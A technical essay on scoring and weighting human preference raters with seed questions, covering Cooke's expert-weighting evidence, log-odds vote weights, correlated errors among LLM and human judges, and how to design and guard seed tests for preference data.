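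If the differences between experts were due only to luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded those of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. It exceeded the scrambled median in 42 studies, when chance would predict about half. Scrambling reproduced very high scores more easily than very low ones, which suggests that poor performance was more consistent than good performance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

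They then argue that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights because experts really do differ, but this does not follow. Ten questions may give too poor an estimate of who is better, in which case equal weights may still perform better. Consistency within one session could also have causes other than skill. An expert could be tired throughout, or the seed questions could be related, which can make even perfectly calibrated experts look bad, as in Calleo's simulations. Scrambling breaks up the runs of misses that related questions produce, so a real panel could look more uneven than its scrambled versions even if everyone were equally skilled. These explanations probably do not account for the entire effect, but they make the very small p-values less impressive.

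### Better single estimates

Many users want one number rather than a range, and the usual way to get it is to average the experts' best guesses. Cooke and colleagues took a plain average of the experts' medians as their benchmark and compared it with two alternatives. Both alternatives combined the experts' whole distributions and took the median of the result, one using equal weights and the other using item weights.

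Over 570 questions, the benchmark's error was on average 1.46 times that of the equal-weight median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted median. The paper reports these ratios as improvements of "46%" and "65%", which correspond to reductions in error of about 32% and 39%.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining distributions before taking a median, which requires no seed questions. One question asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, probably because a few very high guesses pulled it up, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. The weighting accounts only for the step from 1.46 to 1.65, which makes the error about 12% smaller.

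Even that figure comes from the questions used to set the weights. Evidence from other questions is mixed but mostly favours performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that in Eggstaff's 75 million held-out predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median 74% of the time. But Cooke mentioned an earlier Delft analysis that found no significant difference in closeness to the truth.

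### Is weighting worth the trouble?

In a 2015 exchange in *Risk Analysis*, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the critics think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke objected in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had ignored the large public record of experts' performance. They answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle how useful the weights are.

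Cooke's data are extensive, and anyone who argues that experts cannot be told apart has to account for them. But nearly all the comparisons reuse seed questions, which analysts choose partly because the answers are available. An experiment could assign similar panels to each method and score both methods on questions that resemble real targets.

The difficulty of performance weighting is not in dispute. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that good seed questions require close study of the subject, and that agreeing on them often takes longer than writing them. They consider it even harder to find analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it to clients. Bolger and Rowe prefer to let experts discuss the question, which needs no seed questions.

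### Tests by other researchers

Hanea and colleagues used data from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. Their 150 participants estimated the probability of events such as Turkey releasing an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date. They worked in groups of about ten, making private estimates, discussing them, and then estimating again. From the third year on, the researchers put the previous year's best performers into a "super-group" without telling them.

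The super-group was more accurate than the other groups in each year that it existed, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the one year with enough data, Hanea and colleagues also weighted the super-group's members by the classical model. This improved accuracy slightly more, but again not significantly, and they measured the improvement on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Discussion also seemed to help, since most participants who changed their estimates moved toward the actual outcome. But no control group estimated twice without discussion, so making a second estimate might have helped by itself.

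The tournament's winner, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, picked a small group of "superforecasters" by their record from a much larger pool of more than 3,000 people. Colson and Cooke count this as support for performance weights, because it amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. The project's results support the idea that past accuracy predicts future accuracy on similar questions. They are weaker support for Cooke's formulas, because the project did not use them and its forecasters also shared information and criticised each other's reasoning.

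Hemming, Hanea and colleagues asked 58 experts 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find (*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*). Only 23 had calibration scores above 0.05. The researchers compared weighting methods in eight groups. The median combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with optimized performance weights. Calibration hardly differed, and the gain came from higher information scores, as in Cooke's collection. In some groups, the optimized combination's best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's.

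Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to. They did not test the weights on new questions, and they had trouble writing seed questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, even for one of the most closely monitored reefs in the world. They think the extra work is justified when the stakes are high, as with valuable fisheries whose mismanagement could lead to a court case.

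### From experts to raters

The most useful finding for preference data is that some people consistently perform better than others on factual questions. If that is true of experts, whom analysts select for their knowledge, it is likely to be true of a large and varied pool of raters. A record of past answers should then help identify raters who miss factual errors.

The main benefit of weighting, though, does not apply when someone chooses between two texts. The remaining benefits are an improvement of about 12% in single estimates, on questions that favoured the weights, and small, uncertain gains in the tournament. The tournament's yes-or-no questions are the closest match to a choice between A and B, but participants answered them with probabilities.

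Expert studies also differ from preference datasets in who answers each question. In an expert study, the same panel answers every question, so finding one excellent person can be enough. In a preference dataset, each pair is typically judged by three to five raters drawn from a larger pool, so the excellent person is usually absent. With weights as uneven as Cooke's, one rater would often decide the pair alone, and the developer would have paid for other votes that barely counted.

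One advantage of raters is that they may judge hundreds of pairs. In Cooke's simulations, an expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time outscored a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time on five seed questions and 14% of the time on ten. A developer can spread many more seed questions over months of a rater's work, which would make the scores steadier.

A developer should also compare weighting raters with simply selecting good ones. Among experts, the gains from weighting came largely from finding the few good ones and ignoring the bad ones. In the tournament, weighting people who had already passed a selection added little. If the same is true of raters, a good screening test might provide most of the benefit without weights.

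All of this evidence comes from questions whose true answers were later observed. It gives some reason to trust a rater with a good factual record on the next factual dispute. None of these researchers tested whether people who are good at estimating coral bleaching or salmonella counts are also better at judging whether an answer is tactful or when a model should refuse a request.

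## Scoring raters who choose between two answers, and weighting their votes

A rater who picks answer A over answer B states no probability, so seed questions can't measure the rater's calibration. They can measure only accuracy, the share of the rater's choices that match the answer key.

If a developer treats every choice as a claim of certainty, Cooke's calibration test gives a score of zero to any rater who makes even one mistake, because something the rater called impossible has happened. A rater who misses one seed question in 100 then gets the same calibration score as one who misses 50. The information score doesn't separate them either, since all raters look equally certain. The developer has to ask raters for more than a choice or find weights that can be calculated from accuracy alone.

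### Asking raters how sure they are

Raters could add a probability to each choice, such as "70% sure that A is better", which can distinguish between raters with the same accuracy. For example, two raters might each get 80 of 100 seed questions right. The first says "80%" every time. The second says "95%" on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right, then says "58%" on the other 40 and gets 23 right. Both are well calibrated, but only the second rater's probabilities show which votes are more likely to be right.

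Two common formulas score a rater's stated probability, and in both a lower score is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. With two options, it ranks raters in the same order as the quadratic rule. The log score, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the rater gave to the correct option, and the same penalty is used to train reward models.

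| Stated confidence | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Log, if right | Log, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Both scores are strictly proper, so raters do best by stating what they believe. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to choices given without a probability, treating each as a forecast of 0 or 1. Such a forecast scores worse on average than the true probability whenever that probability lies between 0 and 1.

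The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. One misclick at 99% confidence can outweigh dozens of good answers, so Li and colleagues cap the penalty. They used both scores as rewards for training language models to judge pairs of answers. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, matched the majority label 87% of the time when trained with the Brier reward, against 85% with the log reward, and was also better calibrated. This is only weak evidence that the Brier score is better for human raters, because another language model supplied the labels.

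Developers also have to say what the probability refers to. In *Judging with Confidence*, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer an answer, which a poll could check. A rater might instead mean a 70% chance that A is factually correct, and checking that requires a factual answer key. Anthropic's eight-step scale recorded how much better one answer was, which differs from probability because a rater can be certain that A is only slightly better.

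Even with stated probabilities, Cooke's calibration test is hard to use. Hanea and Nane note that he proposed a version for discrete answers, but that it has seen little use and needs many more seed questions. With percentiles, every question tests the same claim about the four intervals, so the evidence from ten questions can be combined. A rater who says "60%" on some pairs and "90%" on others is making different claims, and each takes many questions to test. A rater who states 70% confidence on 20 choices but is right only 60% of the time still has a one-in-four chance of getting 14 or more right.

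### The best weight for a vote

Most preference datasets contain only choices, so a developer who wants to weight raters usually has to derive the weights from their accuracy. In 1979, Lloyd Shapley proved which formula is best for merging several votes into one label. Nitzan and Paroush studied the same problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

Let p be the probability that a rater is right. If the rater chooses A, that vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely when A really is better as when B is. The ratio is 9 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. If A and B start out equally likely to be better and the raters make mistakes independently, the odds in favour of A are the ratios of everyone who chose A, multiplied together, divided by the product of the ratios of everyone who chose B. Taking logarithms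 turns the products into sums:

log odds that A is better = (sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over raters who chose A) − (the same sum over raters who chose B)

The answer with the larger sum is more likely to be the better one, so each rater's best weight is

w = log(p/(1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 for a rater who guesses, 0.41 at an accuracy of 60%, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the rater's vote counts for the other answer.

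Shapley and Grofman (1984) point out in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that a rater's weight depends only on that rater's own accuracy. So a developer can calculate the weight once and use it on every pair, whoever else is voting.

The exact weights often make no difference to which answer wins. Shapley and Grofman describe five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. Majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the best voters alone. Log-odds weights raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. Weights of 0.26 for each strong voter and 0.16 for each weak one produce the same decisions, even though the log-odds formula gives a strong voter more than five times the weight of a weak one.

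The proof assumes that A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, which a developer can arrange by shuffling their order. It also assumes that each rater's accuracy is the same on every pair, which is doubtful for someone who knows history but not medicine. Finally, the raters' mistakes must be independent, and the developer must know each rater's accuracy.

The raters must also want the same thing. Nitzan and Paroush assume people with "identical objectives" who differ only in ability. In *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, the experts share a system of norms, and the correct choice is the one that best suits their purpose. Raters who disagree about physically disciplining a pet may not share a purpose, in which case their p has no meaning until someone decides which answers are correct. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no choice is correct in itself,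 the correct choice could be the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would make. That makes p measurable, but it then measures how often a rater agrees with that majority.

If raters state their confidence, it can replace p. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives each vote a weight of log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the rater's stated confidence in that vote. A rater's vote can then have more weight on one pair than on another, much as an expert's can under Cooke's item weights. But someone who says "99%" outvotes eleven raters who say "60%", even if that confidence is undeserved. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reduces this problem by fitting a multiplier for each judge from past answers, so that a judge's confidence counts for less if it has poorly predicted their accuracy.

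### One strong rater against four weak ones

In a panel of five, one rater is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. A correct majority needs three correct votes. When the strong rater is right, at least two of the others are needed, and that many are right 82% of the time. When the strong rater is wrong, at least three of the others are needed, and that many are right 48% of the time. Majority vote is therefore right in 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.48 of cases, or about 79%.

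With log-odds weights, the strong rater has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.62, so the strong rater decides every vote. The panel's accuracy rises to 90%.

The four weak raters never change the result, but their votes help estimate how likely it is to be correct. If all four disagree with the strong rater, the odds that the strong rater is right are 9 divided by 1.5⁴, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 64%. If all four agree, the probability is 98%. Without their votes, a developer would have to estimate 90% every time. Including them lowers the expected log loss from 0.33 to 0.30.

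Suppose the strong rater's true accuracy is only 70%, but the developer still believes it is 90%. The strong rater decides every pair, so the panel is right 70% of the time, compared with 71.7% under a simple majority. The correct weights would let the strong rater win only with the support of at least one other rater, which would raise accuracy slightly above the majority's, to 72.1%.

So the possible gain in this panel is large if the strong rater is exceptional, and negligible if they are only somewhat better than the rest. The loss from overestimating the rater is small by comparison. Under the formula, the strong rater decides every case once their estimated accuracy passes about 84%, and following them beats majority vote as long as their true accuracy is above about 73%. The estimate can therefore be ten points too high without making the results worse than majority vote. Other panels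 may leave less room for error.

### Correcting for uncertain estimates

A developer never knows a rater's accuracy exactly, and short tests give poor estimates. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten seed questions right. In a pool of hundreds of such raters, dozens would score that well by luck.

The log-odds formula makes this worse because it rises steeply near 100%. A rater who gets ten out of ten has a measured accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, so one lucky test would let them outvote everyone else on every future pair.

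The usual correction starts from a prior, a description of what accuracies are plausible before the test. Yanran Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses a flat Beta prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first. If a judge gets c of n test questions right, the weight becomes

w = log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1))

This is the same as adding one right and one wrong answer to every rater's record. Ten right out of ten now gives a weight of log(11), or 2.40. Nine out of ten gives log(5), or 1.61, instead of 2.20, while 90 out of 100 gives 2.11, because the two added answers change a longer record less. A rater with no record gets a weight of zero.

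In the five-rater panel, a weight of 1.61 is just below the other four raters' combined weight of 1.62. But if their accuracies are also estimated from ten questions, with six right each, their weights also shrink, to 0.34 each, and the first rater still outvotes the four combined.

The flat prior pulls every rater's estimated accuracy toward 50%, but it would make more sense to pull it toward the typical rater's accuracy. Suppose earlier data show that raters in the pool average about 70%, and the developer adds seven right and three wrong answers to each record instead of one of each. The first rater's weight is then log(16/4), or 1.39, and the others get log(13/7), or 0.62 each. The first rater now needs one other rater to agree in order to win, which is also the best rule if the first rater's true accuracy is 70%. A prior centred on the pool average moves the weights toward equality when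 records are short and lets them differ more as records grow. How strongly it should pull depends on how much the raters' true accuracies differ, which the developer has to estimate from the whole pool.

### Keeping weak judges or selecting good ones

Selection drops weak raters instead of weighting them. Li compared this with keeping every rater, using four benchmarks of paired answers: JudgeBench, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. The raters were language models and reward models, between 38 and 174 per benchmark, and Li treated each benchmark's labels as correct.

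Li randomly split each benchmark in half 100 times. Each time, Li used one half to measure the judges' accuracy and set the corrected log-odds weights, and the other half to test the result. The table shows the results on two benchmarks when Li used the weighted votes without further adjustment.

| Method | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench log loss | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
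| Majority vote | 70.4% | 0.568 | 90.2% | 0.348 |
| All judges, weighted | 73.9% | 1.224 | 93.6% | 0.411 |
| Top five judges, weighted | 79.3% | 0.589 | 95.9% | 0.214 |

Weighting improved accuracy over a majority vote by about three and a half points on both benchmarks, but it made the log loss worse because its probabilities were far too extreme. On JudgeBench, the weighted vote's log loss was higher than 0.69, the result of predicting 50% for every pair. Selecting the five most accurate judges gave the best accuracy.

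Li then recalibrated the vote, using a curve with three adjustable numbers to convert its probability into a more realistic one. After this step, keeping every judge gave a lower log loss than keeping the top five on all four benchmarks. The largest difference was on RewardBench 2, where the log loss was 0.006 with every judge and 0.013 with the top five. On JudgeBench it was 0.016 against 0.019, and on LLMBar the top ten judges did about as well as the full panel.

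According to Li, weak judges help with confidence even when they don't help pick the winner, because their disagreement shows which pairs are harder. The four weak raters in the five-rater panel help in this way. A known, consistent bias can also be useful. A judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse the votes. Li proves that an ideal forecaster, who knows how every judge behaves, can never do worse by seeing more votes.

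The argument is sound, but the recalibrated figures look too good to support it. A log loss of 0.006 means the method typically gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. Before recalibration, the same judges' weighted votes on RewardBench 2 picked the correct answer only 84% of the time. On JudgeBench, recalibrating a plain majority vote raised its accuracy from 70% to 100%, although the curve's only input was one number per pair, which could not show which majorities were mistaken.

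The most likely explanation is that nearly all the pairs had the same label. Li describes scoring a verdict as correct when it matches the correct side. If the data recorded "correct" and "incorrect" instead of "A" and "B", the right label was always "correct", and the recalibration curve could learn to predict that label whatever the judges said. The recalibrated results would then be no evidence for keeping weak judges. The results before recalibration don't have this problem, and they favour selection. This fits the earlier finding that much of the gain among experts came from identifying the few best.

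Two of Li's appendices cover six preference datasets with no known right answers, including PRISM and data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Li tested more than ten possible signals of reliability, such as the rater's English proficiency, the rater's fatigue, and how many people had reviewed an item, and gave more weight to comparisons that looked more reliable. In four datasets, the best signals changed the log loss by 0.0002 or less, well within the 0.005 margin Li had set for "no effect". In the other two, the original Arena data and UltraFeedback, Li's table lists even the best signal as harmful.

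These null results don't directly test the proposal, because Li weighted comparisons by indirect signs, not by the raters' scores on seed questions. But they do suggest that a developer cannot replace the seed questions with convenient substitutes. Weighting by language ability made no measurable difference on 22,000 PRISM comparisons, even though language ability seems a plausible guide to who judges English text well.

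### When raters make the same mistakes

Adding weaker judges lowered the accuracy of Li's weighted vote by more than five points on JudgeBench, almost certainly because many judges were wrong on the same pairs. Accuracy could not have fallen if the judges' mistakes had been independent and their accuracies well measured.

A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel:

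effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Five raters with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.8 independent votes. Adding more raters cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is five in this case.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

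Weighting did almost nothing to close that gap. Kohli based each model's weight on its accuracy on separate questions, and the panel's score rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. The score did not change on two similar tasks or on preference pairs from RewardBench. The models' accuracies on the main task ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weighting had little room to improve the score.

People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human votes on these tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate comes from drawing votes at random from the pooled answers to each question. It accounts for some questions being hard for everybody, but it would miss a group of people who share a particular misconception. The answer key was also the majority view of the same people.

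More accurate model judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a 0.56 correlation, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Under the log-odds formula, a unanimous verdict from three such judges would be wrong about once in 1,500 pairs, but the true rate must be far higher.

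In the same study, smaller open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had little in common with the leading models' errors. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a safety dataset. A panel of only the three best models did better on RewardBench, at 93.3%.

For human raters, the effect of shared mistakes on the weights depends on which raters share them. If the four weak raters in the five-rater panel all learned the same wrong fact from the same source, their votes amount to one vote with 60% accuracy. Majority vote would then be right 60% of the time instead of 79%, while following the strong rater would be right 90% of the time. Even if the strong rater's true accuracy were 70%, following them would beat the majority by ten points. Shared ignorance among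 weak raters therefore makes weighting more valuable. This case is realistic because several raters are more likely to share a gap in knowledge than a misclick.

Shared mistakes among highly weighted raters lower the panel's accuracy. Suppose three raters, each right 80% of the time, always agree because they had the same training, and two others, each right 75% of the time, judge independently. Log-odds weights give the three a total of 4.16 and the two 2.20, so the three always win and the panel is right 80% of the time. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating such a bloc as a single voter. The bloc's weight is then 1.39, so the other two outvote it when they agree, and the panel's accuracy rises to 86%.

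A group of judges can make the same errors even when the average correlation between all the judges' votes is low. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on some pairs so that one group of judges would be wrong together. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. In the unaltered data, removing one cluster of judges with related errors corrected 104 of the 319 RewardBench pairs that the majority had judged wrongly. That count leaves out the pairs that the majority had judged correctly, so it doesn't show how often removing the cluster would make a correct decision wrong. Their methods for giving related votes less weight didn't consistently improve on majority vote.

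Kohli also tried choosing weights from the full table of correlations. This closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than a plain majority on another task. Such weights would be even harder to estimate for human raters. When each pair of answers gets only a few votes, two raters from a large pool seldom judge the same pair unless it is a seed question. If both raters are right 90% of the time, they will miss the same seed question about once in 100 when their errors are independent, and five or six times in 100 when the correlation is 0.5. A hundred shared questions might be enough to detect that difference for one pair of raters, but a pool of 100 raters would require estimating a correlation for each of 4,950 pairs.

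## Designing seed questions for preference raters

The weights in the previous section help only if a rater's skill on seed questions carries over to pairs without a known answer. Hanea and Nane call this one of the main assumptions of the classical model, and their rules for choosing seed questions are meant to make it more likely to hold.

### Rules from expert elicitation

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by time. The subject can be the same as that of the target questions or a neighbouring one. The answer can lie in the future, or it can already exist but be unseen by the experts. Predictions in the same subject are the most desirable, and past values from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Most studies use either past values from the same subject or predictions in a neighbouring one.

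For example, a panel estimating the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030 could first estimate figures from an official report due next month. When no such data exist, seed questions can cover similar cases. Before asking about a parasite that had newly infected one oyster species, analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the first species.

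Seeds and targets share a format because skill at one kind of task may not transfer to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who did better at giving percentiles tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. The seeds should also be varied and require judgment under uncertainty, not just memory for facts. If the targets span several disciplines, the seeds should cover each of them. Analysts can ask the seeds first or mix them at random with the targets. Mixing spreads the effects of tiredness over both.

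Cooke recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of a day or more. Both numbers come from experience and apply to experts who give percentiles, which carry more information than a choice between A and B.

### Seeds for preference pairs

If seed questions must match the target questions, each should be a prompt with two answers. A quiz is easier to write but doesn't test the same skill. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), which compares videos that explain research papers, required raters to answer seven of ten background questions correctly before they judged any video. That checks whether raters know the subject, but not whether they can tell which of two explanations is better.

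The simplest suitable seed is a pair of answers, one with a planted factual error. For example, two summaries of the Apollo 11 mission might be equally good, except that one states that Michael Collins walked on the Moon, though he stayed in orbit. This seed measures whether a rater notices and checks factual claims, and it could predict choices between other answers that differ in accuracy. To make the seed more like a real target, the developer can plant the error in the better-written answer, but a rater might then spot the error and still prefer that answer for its style. Asking "which answer is more accurate?" would remove this ambiguity, but the question would no longer match a target that asks which answer is better.

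For code, the developer can show raters two programs and run both on hidden tests. Suppose two functions count the days between dates, and one wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. Choosing the correct function requires reading code closely and thinking of unusual inputs. Raters who do this well may also choose well between programs without tests, but their success is weak evidence that they can judge which program is easier to maintain.

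Medical seed questions can come from old cases. The prompt describes a patient's symptoms at the first visit, the two answers suggest different diagnoses, and a later biopsy has confirmed one of them. These questions measure clinical reasoning, and could predict how well a rater chooses between other answers about diagnosis or which test to order. They would not show who can judge the kindest way to deliver bad news. The answer key also depends partly on luck, because sometimes the patient has a rare disease and the far-fetched answer is correct instead of the sensible one.

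Forecasts come closest to the kind of seed that Hanea and Nane like best. If the prompt asks whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month, one answer might argue for a probability of 80% and the other for 30%. Once the bank decides, the answer closer to the outcome counts as the right one. Such pairs measure how well a rater weighs evidence and arguments, which could matter for target pairs about policy or business decisions. The outcome also adds noise, because if the true probability is 80%, the better answer will still be marked wrong one time in five, and even an ideal rater would score only 80% on these pairs. Raters' scores on medical cases and forecasts are therefore comparable only if the raters judged the same pairs or equally uncertain ones.

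A test can also check whether raters recognise that a question has no clear answer. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset, screened workers with ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, workers had to flag at least one of these as ambiguous and answer nearly all the unambiguous questions correctly. A preference test could likewise include pairs of equally good answers, with "no difference" as the correct choice.

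Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, agree with the elicitation rules that seeds should look like ordinary pairs, but they want the right answer to be nearly certain, because a pair that splits opinion evenly can't distinguish a careful rater from a guesser. To find such pairs with little effort, they select the ones on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the top tenth of pairs by confidence.

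Seeds chosen this way are good for catching raters who aren't paying attention. But almost any attentive rater will get them right, so they can't identify the skilled ones. They also reward agreement with the old reward model. To set weights, a developer also needs harder seeds whose correct answers are based on outside evidence, such as test results or a biopsy.

### How many seeds a rater needs

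As the previous section showed, a rater with an accuracy of 70% gets at least nine of ten seeds right about 15% of the time. The number of seeds needed to measure an accuracy p to within d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For a rater accuracy of p = 0.7 and a margin of error of d = 0.05, the number of seeds required is 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 320. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many seeds. Distinguishing two levels of skill can take far fewer if the levels differ widely.

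| Aim | Seeds per rater |
|---|---|
| Tell a 60% rater from a 90% rater, with about a 5% risk of error either way | 20 |
| Measure an accuracy of 70% to within 15 points | 36 |
| Measure it to within 10 points | 81 |
| Tell a 70% rater from an 80% rater, with about a 5% risk of error either way | 200 |
| Measure an accuracy of 70% to within 5 points | 323 |

Twenty seeds are therefore enough to identify guessers, but not to rank competent raters.

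Good combined labels may not require precise individual scores. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how a worker who can answer a fixed number of questions should divide them between seeds and targets. They studied numerical estimates, such as the prices of household goods. In their simplest model, workers differ only in how far they tend to guess too high or too low, and the average squared error of the combined estimates is proportional to

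(1/r) × (1 + 1/k)

where r is the number of workers per target and k the number of seeds per worker. More seeds shrink the second factor, but with diminishing returns, and each one uses up an answer that could have raised r. The best k is close to the square root of the worker's total number of questions, or about 30 in 1,000. If workers differ in how noisy their guesses are, which is more like differing in accuracy, the best number is about 43.

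The rule may not hold exactly for choices between two answers, but the trade-off is the same. If a rater is right 70% of the time, thirty seed questions measure that accuracy only to within about 16 points. That may be precise enough for weighting votes, since moderate errors in the weights often don't change the winner, but it is too imprecise for deciding whom to dismiss.

### Cost, adaptive tests and separate subjects

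At Lambert's figure of $1 to $10 per human label, 320 seeds cost between $320 and $3,200 per rater, not counting the cost of writing them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that preparing enough test items to represent the real data takes a lot of lead time. Some projects save money by not paying raters for the test. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) objects that those who fail have then worked for nothing.

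An adaptive test uses fewer seeds by stopping once the result is clear. Suppose the aim is to tell raters who are right 90% of the time from raters who are right 60% of the time. A right answer is 1.5 times as likely from a 90% rater, and a wrong answer is four times as likely from a 60% rater. The developer multiplies these ratios together as the answers come in and stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way. Starting with eight right answers is enough to pass, and starting with three wrong answers is enough to fail. On average the test takes roughly 10 to 13 seeds instead of 20. The developer can also adjust the difficulty during the test, since a seed that a rater is almost sure to get right gives little information about that rater.

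Separate scores for each subject would match weights to skills better, but they require many more seeds. Measuring accuracy to within ten points in each of five subjects takes about 400 seeds per rater. Still, a single score may not be enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' inconsistency depended on the combination of rater and subject, and that demographic and psychological traits predicted it too weakly to be useful for screening or weighting.

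A compromise is to pull each subject score toward the rater's overall score, much as the prior in the previous section pulls short records toward the pool average. If a rater is right on 80% of seeds overall but on only five of ten medical seeds, adding eight hypothetical right answers and two wrong ones to the medical record gives a medical score of 13 out of 20, or 65%.

Seed questions also require control over what raters see. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that a company can't use seed questions to test chatbot users who compare two answers to their own prompts, because the company doesn't choose the prompts.

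### How seed tests fail

Raters can sometimes tell which questions are seeds. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) notes that seeds from a small pool come up repeatedly, so workers learn to identify them. A rater who recognises every seed could get 95% of them right and guess on everything else. The log-odds formula would give this rater a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time. It is not clear how often this happens. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini found that workers with a tool that flagged likely seeds spent more time on those but did not neglect the rest.

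Never showing a rater the same seed question twice helps, but a large pool of questions is expensive, and longer tests expose more of it. Raters can also share answers or look them up. Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator on a video call when experts work remotely on questions about the past, but consider this unnecessary if all the answers lie in the future. A developer can't supervise hundreds of raters working from home, which makes forecasting questions more attractive despite the noise and the wait for answers.

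AI makes cheating much easier. In a survey of 155 researchers by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44% had noticed text written by language models in what they collected from crowdworkers. The most common clues were a distinctive writing style and unusually fast answers. These clues are little help with preference ratings, because a choice between A and B has no writing style and a rater can wait before clicking.

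Seeds may even reward raters who cheat by having a language model answer for them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how people and language models label texts, and took precautions against such cheating, such as disabling copy and paste. The 165 crowdworkers agreed with the original human labels less often than the models did. A rater who passes every question to a model as accurate as the leading models Hossain and colleagues tested could therefore earn a very high weight, and the developer would be paying a person's rate for preferences that came from a model.

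Wrong answer keys make good and weak raters harder to tell apart. If one key in ten is wrong at random, a perfect rater scores 90% and a 70% rater scores 66%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. Errors that are not random can do more damage. If whoever wrote the key missed a subtle mistake, the raters who notice it are marked wrong.

*SemStyle* (2018), an image-captioning project, revised or removed seed questions that workers consistently got wrong. This is a sensible way to find faulty answer keys, but dropping every question that most raters miss also drops the ones that only the best raters get right. Rechecking the evidence for the answer key before removing a question is safer.

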